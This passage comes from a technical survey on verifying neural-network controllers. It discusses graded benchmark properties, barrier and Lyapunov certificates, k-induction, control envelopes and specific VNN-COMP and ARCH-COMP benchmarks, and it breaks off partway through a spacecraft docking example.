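All of these controllers are small and read a handful of measurements. Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system whose controller works from camera images, with a second network standing in for the camera. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the system's states, defined by the car's speed and its distance to an obstacle, into 10,000 cells. They could verify at most three control steps joined into one network, which left 3,868 cells unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues resolved 1,116 of these. For 1,105 of them, a short calculation showed that drag stops the car in time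 even if the controller never brakes. Analysing the network resolved the other 11, and 2,752 cells remain unresolved.

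## Weakening a property by degrees

As the previous section described, JuliaReach verified the quadrotor and CORA verified CartPole only from smaller starting sets than intended. Each result shows that the tool can handle one smaller task, but not where its limit lies. To find the limit, a benchmark designer needs a graded family, a series of claims in which each implies all the weaker ones.

In such a family, a proof at one level also proves every weaker level, and a counterexample at one level refutes every stronger level. Any unresolved levels lie between the strongest level proved and the weakest level refuted, and the property stops being true somewhere in that gap.

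### Five quantities to vary

Most safety properties require an acceptable outcome in every situation in a given set. A designer can weaken such a property by removing situations from the set or by accepting more outcomes. Adjusting any of the following quantities does one or the other.

| Quantity | Weaker setting | What an engineer could do with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fewer steps | Run the controller for that long, then hand over to a backup that can keep the system safe from there |
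| Starting set | A smaller set inside the original | Switch the controller on only in those states |
| Safety margin or allowed violation | A looser limit | Design the rest of the machine to absorb an error of that size |
| Disturbance | Smaller disturbances | Operate only in, say, winds up to that strength |
| Part of the state space covered | Fewer regions | Use a backup controller everywhere else |

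Shortening the horizon T weakens a property that requires the system to avoid unsafe states at every step up to T, but it strengthens one that requires the system to reach a goal by step T, because the system has less time. If a reach-avoid property uses the same T for both requirements, changing T weakens one and strengthens the other, so the designer has to vary the two horizons separately to weaken the property.

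Short horizons are also useful in training. The method in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) raises the horizon in stages until the controller is verifiably safe for the full K steps. At stage k, the controller has to be safe at every step up to and including k, and the method stores states that came close to being unsafe to return to later. It also trains separate controllers for different parts of the starting set.

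Two starting sets are ordered only if one lies inside the other, so a large box and a small box around different points may not be ordered. Sensor error sets a practical lower limit on a set's width, because nobody can tell whether the machine is in a set narrower than that error.

The usefulness of a looser safety limit depends on what the limit represents. If a cable can carry 1 per cent more than its rated current without damage, a proof that allows a 1 per cent violation may be all the engineer needs. If the limit is a wall, a proof that a drone goes at most 10 centimetres into it is useful only for comparing verifiers. The levels useful in practice are then stricter than the requirement, such as staying half a metre from the wall, because they leave room for errors in the model of the drone.

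For disturbances, a designer can either fix their size and ask whether the system stays safe, or ask how strongly the system amplifies them. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, take the second approach. Suppose the system runs twice from the same starting state, with disturbances d and d′ and outputs e and e′. Its gain is at most g if, adding up over the time steps,

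Σ‖e − e′‖² ≤ g² · Σ‖d − d′‖²

for every such pair of runs. A smaller g is a stronger claim. One of their test systems takes its spacecraft from the ARCH-COMP docking benchmark but has a new controller, in which a network adds a correction to a standard linear controller. A condition that represents every layer of the network proved a gain of at most 1.15. The best version of the paper's own cheaper method proved 1.23. The small-gain test, which replaces the whole network by one bound on its sensitivity, got no lower than 1.79. If the engineer can accept a total deviation of 1 (the square root of the left-hand sum), these bounds allow disturbances of total size 0.87, 0.81 and 0.56. With a single pass mark of 1.5, the first two results would have looked the same.

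Coverage matters when the verifier checks a claim region by region, as in the emergency braking system with its 10,000 cells. The percentage of regions proved is easy to report, but a higher percentage is not always a stronger result, because a tool that proves 60 per cent of the cells may miss some that another tool proves while covering only 50 per cent. To get a family of properties ordered by strength, the designer has to fix a series of nested regions in advance.

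Network size and control step length also affect how hard verification is. But changing either one changes the system, not just the property, so a proof at one setting does not establish the property at another.

### A family of horizons

The one-state system from the previous section is simple enough that we can work out a whole family of properties. The controller multiplies the state x by 0.9 at every step. Let the starting states fill the interval [−0.1, 0.1], and let a state be unsafe if |x| ≥ 1. Level T of the family is the claim that no run becomes unsafe within T steps. Every level is true, since |x| never exceeds 0.1, so any failure to prove one is due to the verification method.

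Interval analysis that treats controller and plant separately widens the computed set by a factor of 1.1 per step. With one starting piece, the computed limit is 0.1 × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 0.985 after 24 steps and about 1.083 after 25, so the method proves level 24 but not level 25.

To get further, it can cut the starting set into N equal pieces. The outermost piece has its centre at 0.1(1 − 1/N) and a half-width of 0.1/N. The centre shrinks by 0.9 per step while the half-width grows by 1.1, so the computed limit after T steps is

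0.1(1 − 1/N) · 0.9^T + (0.1/N) · 1.1^T.

The first term soon becomes negligible. At T = 40, the second is about 4.53/N. Four pieces give a limit of 1.13, which is too large, and five give 0.91, which is enough. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Steps to prove | Pieces, one state | Pieces, four states | Pieces if the method links state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
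| 40 | 5 | 625 | 1 |
| 60 | 31 | 923,521 | 1 |
| 80 | 205 | 1,766,100,625 | 1 |

The third column assumes a system with four state variables, each needing as many pieces as this one, and a tool that cuts every axis equally finely. Five pieces per axis make 5⁴ = 625 boxes, and 31 per axis make 31⁴ = 923,521. The tool could avoid this growth by analysing the variables one at a time if they did not affect each other, but in most real plants they do.

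The last column shows results for the method that keeps the link between state and action. The method is exact for this system, so it proves every horizon with one piece. A benchmark with only level 24 would not distinguish it from plain interval analysis. A benchmark with only level 80 would, but it would give the same result for a tool that can handle 200 pieces as for a tool that can handle only one.

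### The strongest level proved

A natural score for a graded family is the strongest level that a tool proves within a fixed budget, such as ten minutes on a given machine. In the example, suppose the budget allows 1,000 pieces. With one state, interval analysis proves 96 steps. With four states, it can divide each axis into only five parts, because six would make 1,296 pieces, and it proves 41 steps. Ten times the budget raises these scores to 120 and 48.

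The score should be reported with the budget, the machine and the weakest level for which anyone has found a counterexample. If a tool proves 41 steps and there is a counterexample at 45, its result is close to the best possible. If nobody has found a counterexample at any level, either the tool or the controller may be setting the limit. If a tool proves the strongest level, its score is only a minimum, and the family needs stronger levels.

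Because the levels are ordered, a binary search can find the strongest of 100 levels that a verifier can prove in about seven runs. The search can miss that level, however, because verifiers use heuristics and may time out on a weak claim even when they can prove a stronger one. The stronger proof implies the weak claim, so the tool should get credit for both, but a search that tries the weak claim first will go on to test only weaker ones. Running every level is safer when there are only a few.

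The POLAR-Express experiments show that tools with the same verdict can perform very differently. When Wang and colleagues ran six other tools or combinations on the twelve-state quadrotor, five got the verdict "unknown" and one crashed. Among the five, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, stopped after one control step, while JuliaReach's sets blew up only after 25. These step counts are only a rough substitute for proved horizons, since a tool can compute a set for step 25 that is already too large to prove anything. They are also meaningless if the tool is unsound. For example, the version of CORA tested in 2023 computed sets for this problem that did not contain the simulated trajectories.

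### Two quantities at once

If the designer varies two quantities, the result is a frontier that gives the strongest setting of one that the tool can prove for each setting of the other. The following table shows this frontier for interval analysis on the one-state system, with the unsafe region unchanged.

| Starting radius | Steps proved with 1 piece | Steps proved with 10 pieces |
|---|---|---|
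| 0.05 | 31 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 31 |

The ten-piece method does better than the one-piece method at every radius, so a single number would have ranked them the same way. A hypothetical third tool that tracks the link between state and action, but runs out of memory after 30 steps at any radius, would not beat the ten-piece method at any of these radii. It would beat the one-piece method at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and lose to it by one step at 0.05. The ranking of those two depends on whether the engineer needs a long run from a small set or a shorter run from a large one. Averaging over the table would require weighting these two needs, and a benchmark designer has no good basis for choosing the weights.

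The frontier can also record how much computation a proof takes or how large a problem the method can handle. In another experiment from their gain study, Wang and colleagues varied the depth of the network. The most precise condition proved a gain of 6.41 at 60 layers but gave no result at 80 or more. The paper's less computationally demanding method, combined with a precise estimate of the network's sensitivity, proved 6.49 at 100 layers but gave no result at 5,000. With a faster estimate, it proved 6.92 at 5,000 layers. All three methods are therefore useful. Only the gain is an ordered quantity here, since each depth involves a different network.

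### Spacing the levels

Levels that are too far apart hide differences between tools. If the one-state family had only levels 24 and 80, interval analysis with one piece and with 100 pieces would both score 24, although the second can prove 72 steps. The quadrotor result at the start of this section has the same problem. JuliaReach failed with the full starting set and succeeded with one that was a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, so the limit could be anywhere in between.

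It makes sense to space levels by the work they require. In the one-state family, levels 24, 48, 72 and 96 take 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 pieces, so each level takes ten times as much work as the one before. With four states, a tenfold increase in boxes is enough for only about six more steps, so the levels should be closer together. The designer of a real benchmark doesn't know these numbers in advance but can estimate them by running a few tools on widely spaced levels and then adding more levels where the results change.

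It is also a problem if every tool fails at the same level. Suppose that a drone passes close to an obstacle at step 17 and no tool can prove that it misses. Every tool will then fail at levels 17, 25 and 40 for the same reason. The family only measures whether a tool can handle that one pass, not how well it handles long horizons. Adding longer horizons won't help, but the designer could move the obstacle away by degrees or add a second family that starts after the pass.

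VNN-COMP 2026 had a benchmark whose levels all seem to be too strong. It tests whether networks that recognise traffic signs keep the same answer when pixels change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. There are three networks and three images for each, giving 45 instances. In the results of Ladner and colleagues, no tool proved any of them, and the best tool found 36 counterexamples. These are less informative than they look, because a counterexample for changes of up to 3 also counts for 5, 10 and 15. The 36 violated instances could therefore come from as few as eight or nine images. The benchmark would need smaller perturbations, such as changes to fewer pixels, to show what the tools can prove about these networks.

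The Lyapunov benchmark in the same competition has 80 instances, which concern a drone controller and a Lyapunov function V, a certificate whose value should keep falling as the system approaches its target. Each instance covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Two tools settled all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. No other tool proved any. Testing thinner rings, each nested inside one of the present ones, might show how close the other tools came, which the current results do not.

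### A power-grid benchmark with tolerances

The open-loop VNN-COMP benchmark ml4acopf is a practical example of an allowed violation. It is named after AC optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator settings that meet electricity demand at the lowest cost without breaking the grid's physical limits. Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, so engineers train neural networks to predict the solution from the loads.

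It checks four types of constraint:

- power balance: at every node of the grid, or bus, the net power equals the sum of the flows in the connected lines
- thermal limits: the flow in each line stays within its limits
- generation bounds: each generator's active and reactive power stays within its limits
- voltage bounds: the voltage magnitude stays within its limits

Power balance is an equation, and a trained network will practically never satisfy an equation exactly for every load in a continuous range. The exact property is therefore almost certainly false, and a proof is impossible. As Ladner and colleagues report, the benchmark's designers acknowledge that some constraints are hard to meet and ask instead whether the worst violation stays within a tolerance. The benchmark's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives the condition for active power at bus i as

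|imbalance at i| ≤ max(0.001, 0.01 × load at i).

The property allows the network an error of up to 1 per cent of the load, or up to 0.001 where the load is below 0.1. Reactive power has a matching condition.

The verifier has to check this for a range of loads around a reference case known to have a feasible solution. Each load varies by up to a chosen percentage, plus some random noise. The designers concede that these variations do not exactly match physical laws. The benchmark calculates the violations inside the network because the old VNN-LIB format had no trigonometric functions, so verifiers have to handle sines, cosines and squares as well as ReLUs.

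This leaves two quantities to set, the size of the load variation and the tolerance. The designers adjusted both by running a simple gradient attack and checking whether it easily found a counterexample. The attack fails on the final instances, so each property is more likely to be true, though some could still be false. This check also does not remove instances that are too easy.

In the 2026 results, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 68 of the 69 instances (98.6 per cent), and the next three settled 66, 48 and 40. Six of the instances α,β-CROWN settled were counterexamples that the designers' attack had missed. SuperSimple, the deliberately simple baseline, found none of the six but proved 17 instances (24.6 per cent). The benchmark still separates most of the tools, but the best tools have almost no room to improve.

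A graded version could repeat each instance with tolerances of, say, 3, 1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent and record the smallest one that each tool proves. For some networks, a verifier can instead compute a bound on the worst violation directly. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) does this by adding ReLU layers that output the largest of a set of possible violations, which the verifier then bounds in one run. A few such layers can compute this maximum because the larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a).

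Attacks can also help show how far a property must be weakened. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) required a large error and searched for the smallest perturbation that causes it, rather than fixing the perturbation and searching for an error. On a 14-bus grid, a change of 0.04 per unit (a fraction of the grid's reference value) from a training point was enough to cause the error. That network predicts power flows rather than optimal settings, so the number does not carry over to ml4acopf. But the same search on a benchmark's own networks would give the designer a level at which the property is definitely false, and any level worth proving has to be weaker than that.

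Changing how the network is trained can also make a proof possible, without loosening the tolerance. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, added the worst-case violation to the training loss, then verified all operational constraints for networks on grids of 57 to 793 buses. An engineer would prefer a better network to a weaker claim about the old one, but a benchmark designer may not, because a better network can make the instances too easy.

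### Perturbation sizes in engine monitoring

The aerospace company Collins contributed a VNN-COMP benchmark that varies the size of a perturbation more explicitly. The benchmark's three networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or an engine, from recent sensor readings. They inform maintenance crews or pilots but do not control the aircraft.

Some of the properties require the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require it to move in the right direction when inputs shift by 5 to 20 per cent, or to stay within an expected range for given ranges of inputs. The stability properties could give a frontier because the size of the change and the number of inputs affected can both be adjusted. This requires the instances to share the same original readings and the smaller groups of affected inputs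 to lie inside the larger ones. Picking readings at random for each instance would give a mix of easy and hard tasks with no order among them.

In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The range of perturbations was therefore wide enough to include both true and false properties, but it no longer separates the leading tools. Larger perturbations would probably just produce more counterexamples. Only levels close to where each property stops being true could still separate these tools, and finding them would take a finer search around each set of readings.

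## Replacing one closed-loop property with smaller proof tasks

A proof that a controller is safe for 40 steps does not cover step 41, and each extra step tends to make the proof harder. To prove safety for unlimited time, an engineer can instead look for a single-step property that implies it. Such a property can be false even if the controller is safe, but the verifier analyses only one pass through the controller and the plant, so errors do not accumulate over time.

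### Barrier conditions

In one example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The state consists of the gap p, in metres, and the closing speed w, in metres per second. The cars collide if p drops below zero. The rear car can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its controller picks a new acceleration every half second.

The full property is that p ≥ 0 at every future step. The simplest one-step version is "if p ≥ 0 now, then p ≥ 0 at the next step", but this is false for every controller. If the gap is 1 metre and the closing speed is 10 m/s, the cars collide within half a second however hard the follower brakes. The one-step claim covers this situation even though a good controller would never get into it.

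The claim therefore has to concern a smaller set of states. A barrier certificate is a function B that describes such a set: a state x belongs to it if B(x) ≤ 0. Write f(x) for the state one step after x, with the controller choosing the action. B must meet three conditions:

- start: B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- exclusion: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- preservation: if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

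The long-run claim follows by induction. The start condition ensures that B is at most 0 at step 0, and preservation ensures that if B is at most 0 at one step, it is at most 0 at the next. B is therefore at most 0 at every step, so by exclusion the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For the car, a suitable choice while the gap is closing is

B(p, w) = w²/10 − p.

The term w²/10 is how much the gap shrinks if the follower brakes fully until it stops closing in, so B ≤ 0 means there is still room to brake. In the hopeless situation above, B is 10 − 1 = 9, so preservation no longer has to hold there. Under full braking, the gap and the remaining braking distance shrink by the same amount, so B stays constant and the condition holds.

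A counterexample to preservation is a state x with B(x) ≤ 0 and B(f(x)) > 0. Either the controller or the certificate may be at fault, and simulating the loop from x can help determine which. If the run ends in a collision, the controller is unsafe from x, although the system may never reach x. If the run stays safe, the certificate is probably badly chosen. A timeout without a counterexample may just mean that the verifier is too weak.

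### Using several steps instead of one

Finding the formula w²/10 took some knowledge of braking. A method known as k-induction can sometimes do without it. It keeps the original safe set S but assumes that the system has already been safe for several steps. For a chosen number k, the verifier proves two claims:

- base case: every run from a starting state is in S at steps 0, 1, …, k − 1
- induction step: if k consecutive states of any run are in S, the next state is in S too.

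The base case covers the first k states, and the induction step extends the proof one state at a time indefinitely. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction.

Suppose that the closing speed never exceeds 10 m/s and that the controller brakes fully until the gap stops closing. Braking takes at most two seconds, or four steps. If five consecutive states all have p ≥ 0, the closing speed has reached zero by the fifth, and the gap can't shrink further. The plain property p ≥ 0 therefore passes the induction step with k = 5. It fails with k = 4, because at the fourth state the car may still be closing at 2.5 m/s with no gap left.

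However, the verifier then has to analyse k copies of the controller and plant joined together, which brings back some of the growth in error. For the emergency braking system described earlier, Cai, Fan and Bak could join at most three steps.

Sometimes k-induction fails for every k. For example, suppose a controller ignores closing speeds below 0.1 m/s, and its car starts at exactly the speed of the car ahead. The gap never changes, so the property is true. But for every k there is a state with a tiny closing speed from which the property holds for k steps and then fails. The induction step includes these states even though the system never reaches them. A barrier certificate can still prove the property, because the set of states with w = 0 and p ≥ 0 satisfies all three barrier conditions.

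A counterexample to the base case is a real violation because the run begins at an intended starting state. A counterexample to the induction step, however, may involve only states that the system never visits, and a larger k or a better set may remove it.

### Cersyve: a certificate for the whole state space

The VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve asks verifiers to check barrier conditions for certificates that are themselves neural networks. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe its nine control tasks. Each has a constraint function h, and a state is acceptable if h(x) ≤ 0. The ideal certificate is the worst value that h takes over the whole future run,

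V(x) = max over all t of h(x_t),

because V(x) ≤ 0 then means that the system stays safe forever. A trained network only approximates this function, so somebody has to check two conditions:

- V(x) ≤ 0 implies h(x) ≤ 0
- V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

These are exclusion and preservation. Each involves two functions, but a standard verifier takes one network, so Yang and colleagues merge the functions into one. For preservation, the merged network takes a state x and returns V(x) and V(f(x)). The verifier searches the state space for an x where V(x) is at most 0 and V(f(x)) is positive. For most of the nonlinear tasks, the merged network contains two copies of the certificate and one network that models the plant. Each of the three has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, for a total of 192 ReLU neurons. That is fewer than in an ACAS Xu network, but the verifier has to cover every state rather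 than a small region.

Yang and colleagues trained certificates for all nine tasks and proved them with a mixed-integer solver:

| Task | States | Plant | Constraint | Final proof (s) | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | position within limits | 0.5 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | nonlinear | angle within limits | 3.9 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | nonlinear | avoid a round obstacle | 11.6 | 91% |
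| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | sideways position and heading within limits | 1.4 | 75% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 4 | nonlinear | height and roll angle within limits | 2.9 | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | nonlinear | cart position and pole angle within limits | 171.5 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | nonlinear | avoid a round obstacle | 48.2 | 59% |
| Robot arm | 6 | linear | do not reach past a wall | 5.5 | 40% |
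| Robot dog | 5 | nonlinear | avoid an obstacle | 311.9 | 87% |

A plant with more states can take less time to verify. The six-state robot arm took 5.5 seconds, while the four-state cart and pole took almost three minutes. Yang and colleagues explain that nonlinear plants generally take longer because their merged networks have more linear pieces.

The last column estimates how many of the truly safe states the certificate includes, based on random states and 100-step simulations. This matters because a certificate that is positive everywhere passes both conditions without proving any state safe. No state satisfies V(x) ≤ 0, so none can violate the conditions. This can happen by accident, because training on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified set. Yang and colleagues list its complete disappearance as one way their method can fail.

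The two conditions don't establish that the intended starting states satisfy V(x) ≤ 0, so an engineer still has to show this separately. The proof also covers only a bounded box of states. The induction would fail if a single step could take the system out of the box while V stayed negative, so the engineer has to rule that out too.

A counterexample to the first condition is a fault in the certificate alone, since that condition doesn't involve a control action. A counterexample to the second can come from a fault in either the certificate or the controller. For the robot dog, Yang and colleagues examined an earlier certificate that its developers had used on a real robot without verifying it. They found a state that this certificate classed as safe, but the simulated robot broke the constraint when it started there. The new certificate correctly excluded that state.

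Cersyve tests learned controllers less than its name and setting suggest. In eight of the nine tasks, the controller is a linear formula with limits on its output. The ninth, a robot dog, has a neural controller, but one network fitted to recorded motion replaces both the controller and the plant, so the verifier never analyzes the controller itself.

For VNN-COMP, the proposers supply two versions of each task's certificate, one from initial training and one fine-tuned on counterexamples. The benchmark is designed to produce both counterexamples and proofs, since the first version is likely to have violations and the second is meant to have none. Nine tasks would make 18 networks, but Ladner and colleagues count 12 in the 2026 edition. The results, six proofs and six counterexamples, would fit six tasks with two versions each.

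### Lyapunov conditions on rings

Barrier conditions keep a system away from bad states. A Lyapunov function V shows that it approaches a good one. If the target is the state 0, the conditions are

V(0) = 0, and for every other state x in the region: V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) < V(x).

V falls at every step and can't fall below zero. If V and f are continuous, it can't level off above zero either, so the system converges to the target. A stronger condition also gives a speed. If V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1, applying it t times gives

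V(x_t) ≤ (1 − κ)^t · V(x_0).

For the one-state system that multiplies x by 0.9 at every step, V(x) = x² satisfies this with κ = 0.19, and V drops below a hundredth of its starting value after 22 steps.

The argument requires a region that the system can't leave. This is usually a set of the form V(x) < c that lies inside the area where the condition holds. Since V decreases with every step from this set, the system stays in it, so the set also works as a barrier.

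The LSNC-ReLU benchmark applies these ideas to a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Each of the benchmark's 80 instances covers a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. With c₁ > 0, the ring excludes the area around the target, where the decrease in V shrinks towards zero and slightly loose bounds can no longer confirm it. In the one-state example, V falls by 0.19·V per step, which is 0.19 at V = 1 but only 0.000019 at V = 0.0001.

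Suppose a verifier proves that V falls by at least ε at every step from a point in a ring. The system must then leave the ring through its inner boundary after at most (c₂ − c₁)/ε steps. The proof doesn't cover steps that start inside that boundary, which could throw the system back out, so the centre needs its own proof, perhaps with a linear model that is accurate near the target. The rings must also together cover the whole region, which randomly chosen rings may not do.

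If V rises somewhere in a ring, the decrease condition is false for every region that contains the ring, and a better verifier won't change that. The controller may still stabilize the drone, because a drone can swing away from its target briefly before settling, and a badly chosen V will rise during the swing. Of the 80 rings, 12 contain points where V rises, so this V cannot be used to prove stability on any region that includes one of those rings.

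### When a network replaces the plant

LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines as well as ReLUs. Cersyve also uses networks wherever the plant or the constraint is nonlinear, which is the case in all its tasks except the double integrator and lane keeping.

The resulting proof applies to the model and may not hold for the real system. In the one-state example, suppose the model multiplies x by 0.9, and the real system's next state can differ from the model's by up to 0.01. The set |x| ≤ 0.05 passes the preservation condition for the model, because 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, but the real system can reach 0.055 and leave the set. The larger set |x| ≤ 0.2 passes for both, because 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19, which is below 0.2.

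A margin in the preservation condition can repair this. If the real next state is always within a distance e of the model's prediction, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, it is enough to prove

V(f̂(x)) ≤ −L·e whenever V(x) ≤ 0,

where f̂ is the model. V can then be no higher than 0 at the real next state. But someone has to prove the error bound e over the whole region, which is a separate verification task and brings back the sines and cosines. Cersyve's conditions have no such margin. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that the benchmark remains valid because one can treat the approximate system as the system under study. That is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but it would not be enough for someone who wanted to fly the drone.

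### LinearizeNN: replacing the controller

LinearizeNN, the VNN-COMP benchmark with the taxiing aircraft, simplifies the controller rather than the plant. Camera images are awkward inputs for a verifier, so the benchmark places an image generator network in front of the controller. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings.

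The proposers, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, had previously approximated such a controller by a set of linear models, each for its own region. The benchmark asks whether the approximation is as good as they assumed. For each region the property is

A·x + b + L ≤ N(x) ≤ A·x + b + U,

where A·x + b is the linear model and L and U are the allowed errors. If this holds, a closed-loop tool can replace the large network by the linear model plus an unknown error between L and U. This is much easier to combine with the plant's equations.

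A designer can work backwards from the closed-loop analysis to find how tight the bounds need to be. In the one-state example, a controller error that moves the next state by at most e gives |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.9·|x(t)| + e. A state that starts in the safe set |x| ≤ 1 therefore stays there as long as e is at most 0.1. Proving a bound of 0.01 would test the verifier harder but add nothing to this safety argument. A bound of 0.2 would be easier to prove but too loose to show that the state stays in the set.

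Even with a proof for every region, someone must still carry out the closed-loop analysis and confirm that the aircraft never leaves the regions with a proved model. The image generator must also be able to produce everything relevant that the real camera could see. A counterexample shows only that the linear model's error is larger than stated. The controller may be fine, and the remedy is to split the region in two or allow a larger error.

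### Control envelopes

All of these constructions still give the verifier some model to analyse besides the controller, or leave a closed-loop analysis for later. In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to do the work on the plant first, so that only a claim about the network remains. Their method has four steps:

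1. An engineer writes down a control envelope, a rule that gives all the actions a controller may take in each state.
2. The engineer proves that every controller that obeys the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, and supplies an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves.
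3. A procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action.
4. A network verifier proves that the network's action satisfies this formula at every state in the invariant.

The running example in the paper is a car like the one above. In a simplified version, the invariant is p ≥ w²/10, the condition that there is room to brake. If the controller chooses an acceleration a for half a second, the closing speed becomes w + a/2 and the gap becomes p − w/2 − a/8. As long as the follower is still closing in by then, it needs

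p − w/2 − a/8 ≥ (w + a/2)²/10, with a = N(p, w).

This is the preservation condition again, but with the plant's motion already worked out by hand. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it gives the following limits:

| Gap | What the network may do |
|---|---|
| 20 m | accelerate at up to about 4.1 m/s² |
| 17 m | accelerate at up to about 1.7 m/s² |
| 15 m | hold its speed or brake |
| 12 m | brake at 2.9 m/s² or more |
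| 11 m | brake at 3.9 m/s² or more |
| under 10 m | outside the invariant, so the property makes no demand |

Like property 3 of ACAS Xu, this is a claim about a single evaluation of the network. Unlike that property, which has no logical link to the absence of collisions, this one implies that no collision occurs. It also covers the motion between two decisions, because the proof in step 2 treats time as continuous, whereas Cersyve's conditions concern only the states at successive time steps. If the engineer retrains the network, they have to repeat only step 4.

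The formula multiplies a by w and by itself, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Mosaic, an algorithm developed by Teuber and colleagues, encloses the curved boundaries in straight-line approximations, splits the problem into linear queries and passes them to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic identifies the surrounding region in which the network is linear and checks the exact formula there. This removes false alarms and keeps the method complete. The way Mosaic splits the problem also reduces the number of queries. It needed about 19,000 for an aircraft example, where a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion.

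That example was VerticalCAS, the system whose ten-step property was difficult for the ARCH-COMP tools. Each of its eight networks has 270 ReLU neurons. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe, considered intruders in level flight, and left out the "clear of conflict" advisory. Two networks, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend", passed in about 20 minutes each. In that setting, these two networks' advice never leads to a collision if the aircraft start within the invariant. The exact check was necessary because the straight-line approximations alone had produced false counterexamples for one of the two.

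The other six networks failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, the network told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. In another experiment, a controller steering an airship in changing wind performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. The problem appeared only in unlikely gusts, and Teuber and colleagues found it only through verification.

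A network that violates its envelope is not always dangerous, because an envelope may forbid safe actions. The simplified car envelope is exact, so if the network breaks it for a full half second, even full braking afterwards comes too late. But the property covers the whole invariant, so the violation may occur in a state that this controller never reaches. If step 2 fails, the network is not the cause, and either the envelope is unsafe or the engineer hasn't found the right invariant.

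Someone also has to find the envelope, which is easier for aircraft and cars because researchers have studied them for years. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same approach to highway driving. It starts with a model that guarantees no collisions for unlimited time, then works out what the model implies for a neural controller. Where no such model exists, training a certificate, as in cersyve, is more automatic but may not succeed. Even for the robot arm, the solver found counterexamples 14 times after faster searches had stopped finding any, and it produced the proof on the fifteenth attempt.

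### The 2026 cruise-control benchmark

VNN-COMP 2026 included a new benchmark, adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026. It has one network and 50 instances, each with a time limit of about 100 seconds, and is available only in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of it when they wrote their report.

It is probably not the older cruise-control problem from ARCH-COMP, which is a closed-loop task. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) formally states that problem, with six state variables and 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The front car starts 90 to 110 metres along the road at about 32 m/s, and the follower starts at 10 to 11 metres at about 30 m/s. At every step the gap must be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. In the equations for the two cars in JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, the front car behaves as if given a constant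 braking command of 2 m/s². It would stop after about 16 seconds and then drive backwards, so the problem makes sense only for a limited time.

The benchmark more likely comes from the car example of Teuber and colleagues, which leads to a nonlinear property of a single network. That would explain the benchmark's name and also its format, since the VNN-LIB 2.0 grammar that Roy and colleagues define allows queries to multiply variables. This connection is unconfirmed. Even if it is right, neither cruise-control problem is a special case of the other. The older one lasts five seconds but has a braking car in front, while the newer one would cover unlimited time but assume that the front car never changes speed.

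The role of the 50 instances is also unclear. If they are pieces of one envelope property, all 50 must be proved to show that the car is safe. If they are separate variants with different limits or braking strengths, each proof is a separate result. Until the proposers publish a description, the results can help compare verifiers but cannot support a claim about the car.

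## Spacecraft docking: a benchmark whose full property resisted the tools

Neither the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition nor a separate test in September 2026 produced a proof or a counterexample for the docking benchmark, although it looks easier than most of the suite. A small spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer. The system has four states, its equations of motion are linear, and the requirement lasts only 40 seconds. In the same competition, two tools proved the property for the quadrotor, which has twelve states. Researchers have proved smaller claims about the same kind of spacecraft, either by starting it more slowly or by training a new controller.

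### The craft and its speed limit

The task comes from a set of training environments for aerospace controllers that Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues published in 2022. A passive spacecraft, the chief, sits at the origin of a coordinate system that travels with it along its orbit. A second craft, the deputy, has position (x, y) in metres and velocity (ẋ, ẏ) in metres per second. Its thrusters push it with forces F_x and F_y:

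ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + F_x/m
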